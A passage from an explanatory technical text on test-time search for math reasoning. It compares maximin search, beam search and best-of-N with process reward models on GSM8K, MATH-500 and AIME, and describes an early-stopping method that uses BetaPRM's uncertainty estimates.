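| GSM8K | 1.0 | 1% | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 2.8 | 4% | 2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.6 | 53% | 1.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 8% | 1.1 |

The large percentages come mostly from AIME 2024, where accuracy was so low that solving one or two more problems could double it. The reported range also doesn't match the published results, which give average relative gains of 28%, 3%, 26% and 9% for the four combinations of generator and budget.

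Best-of-N is a harder baseline to beat than plain beam search, which often scored lower in these tests. Maximin search beat best-of-N on GSM8K and MATH-500 in every setting, by up to 4.4 points, but with the Qwen generator it only tied best-of-N on both AIME contests.

In maximin search, going from 16 to 64 candidates raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.0 points with Qwen and 6.4 points with Phi. The extra compute did not raise accuracy on AIME 2024 with either generator. Maximin search takes about 0.3% longer to run than ordinary beam search.

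In another test, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. At one noise level, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%. This shows that maximin search tolerates unreliable scores, but the noise was independent for each candidate, and a PRM on an unfamiliar problem is more likely to overrate a whole group of similar solutions.

### Stopping early

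If accuracy rises and then falls as the pool grows, the simplest remedy is to stop sampling near the peak. Stopping early is less useful in the other phases that Yano and colleagues describe. It loses accuracy where the reward model ends up picking correct solutions as the pool grows, and where accuracy falls from the start, it can do no better than a single sample.

A single limit for all questions would be a poor choice because the phase differs from question to question. A useful rule has to set the limit for each question without knowing which solutions are correct. This is difficult because the scores of correct and wrong solutions are mixed together. If only two or three of 256 solutions to a hard question are correct, the scores provide plenty of information about the wrong solutions but almost none about the correct ones.

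Li and colleagues use BetaPRM's confidence as a substitute for labels, in a method they call Adaptive Computation Allocation:

1. The generator writes a small batch of solutions, and BetaPRM gives each one a score and a margin of uncertainty.
2. If the leader's score minus its margin is higher than every rival's score plus its margin, the program stops and returns the leader.
3. Otherwise, it takes the strongest rival and cuts it off at the first step with a low cautious score, or at the most uncertain step if none is low.
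4. The generator writes new continuations from that point, and the test repeats until the program has used 16 candidates.

Compared with always using 16 candidates, the method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate across four test sets and two versions of BetaPRM. The early stop accounts for the gain in accuracy. Without it, the method was no more accurate than the fixed 16 on any test set and was usually slightly worse. Adding the stop raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.6 points in all eight comparisons. This suggests that extra candidates sometimes caused a wrong answer to be chosen over a correct one, even with only 16 candidates.

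A version that used only a standard PRM's scores to decide when to stop used even fewer tokens but was less accurate. On the MathVision test set, it scored 21.4% with 738,000 tokens, compared with 26.0% with 965,000 tokens for the version that used BetaPRM's learned uncertainty.

This rule can't protect against a wrong solution that the PRM rates highly and confidently, because the search stops as soon as it finds one. Stopping also can't raise accuracy above the peak of the existing curve. With the three-score judge from the earlier calculations, choosing the best N would give the peak accuracy of about 58%, while correcting the one feature the judge overrates would raise accuracy to 67%.
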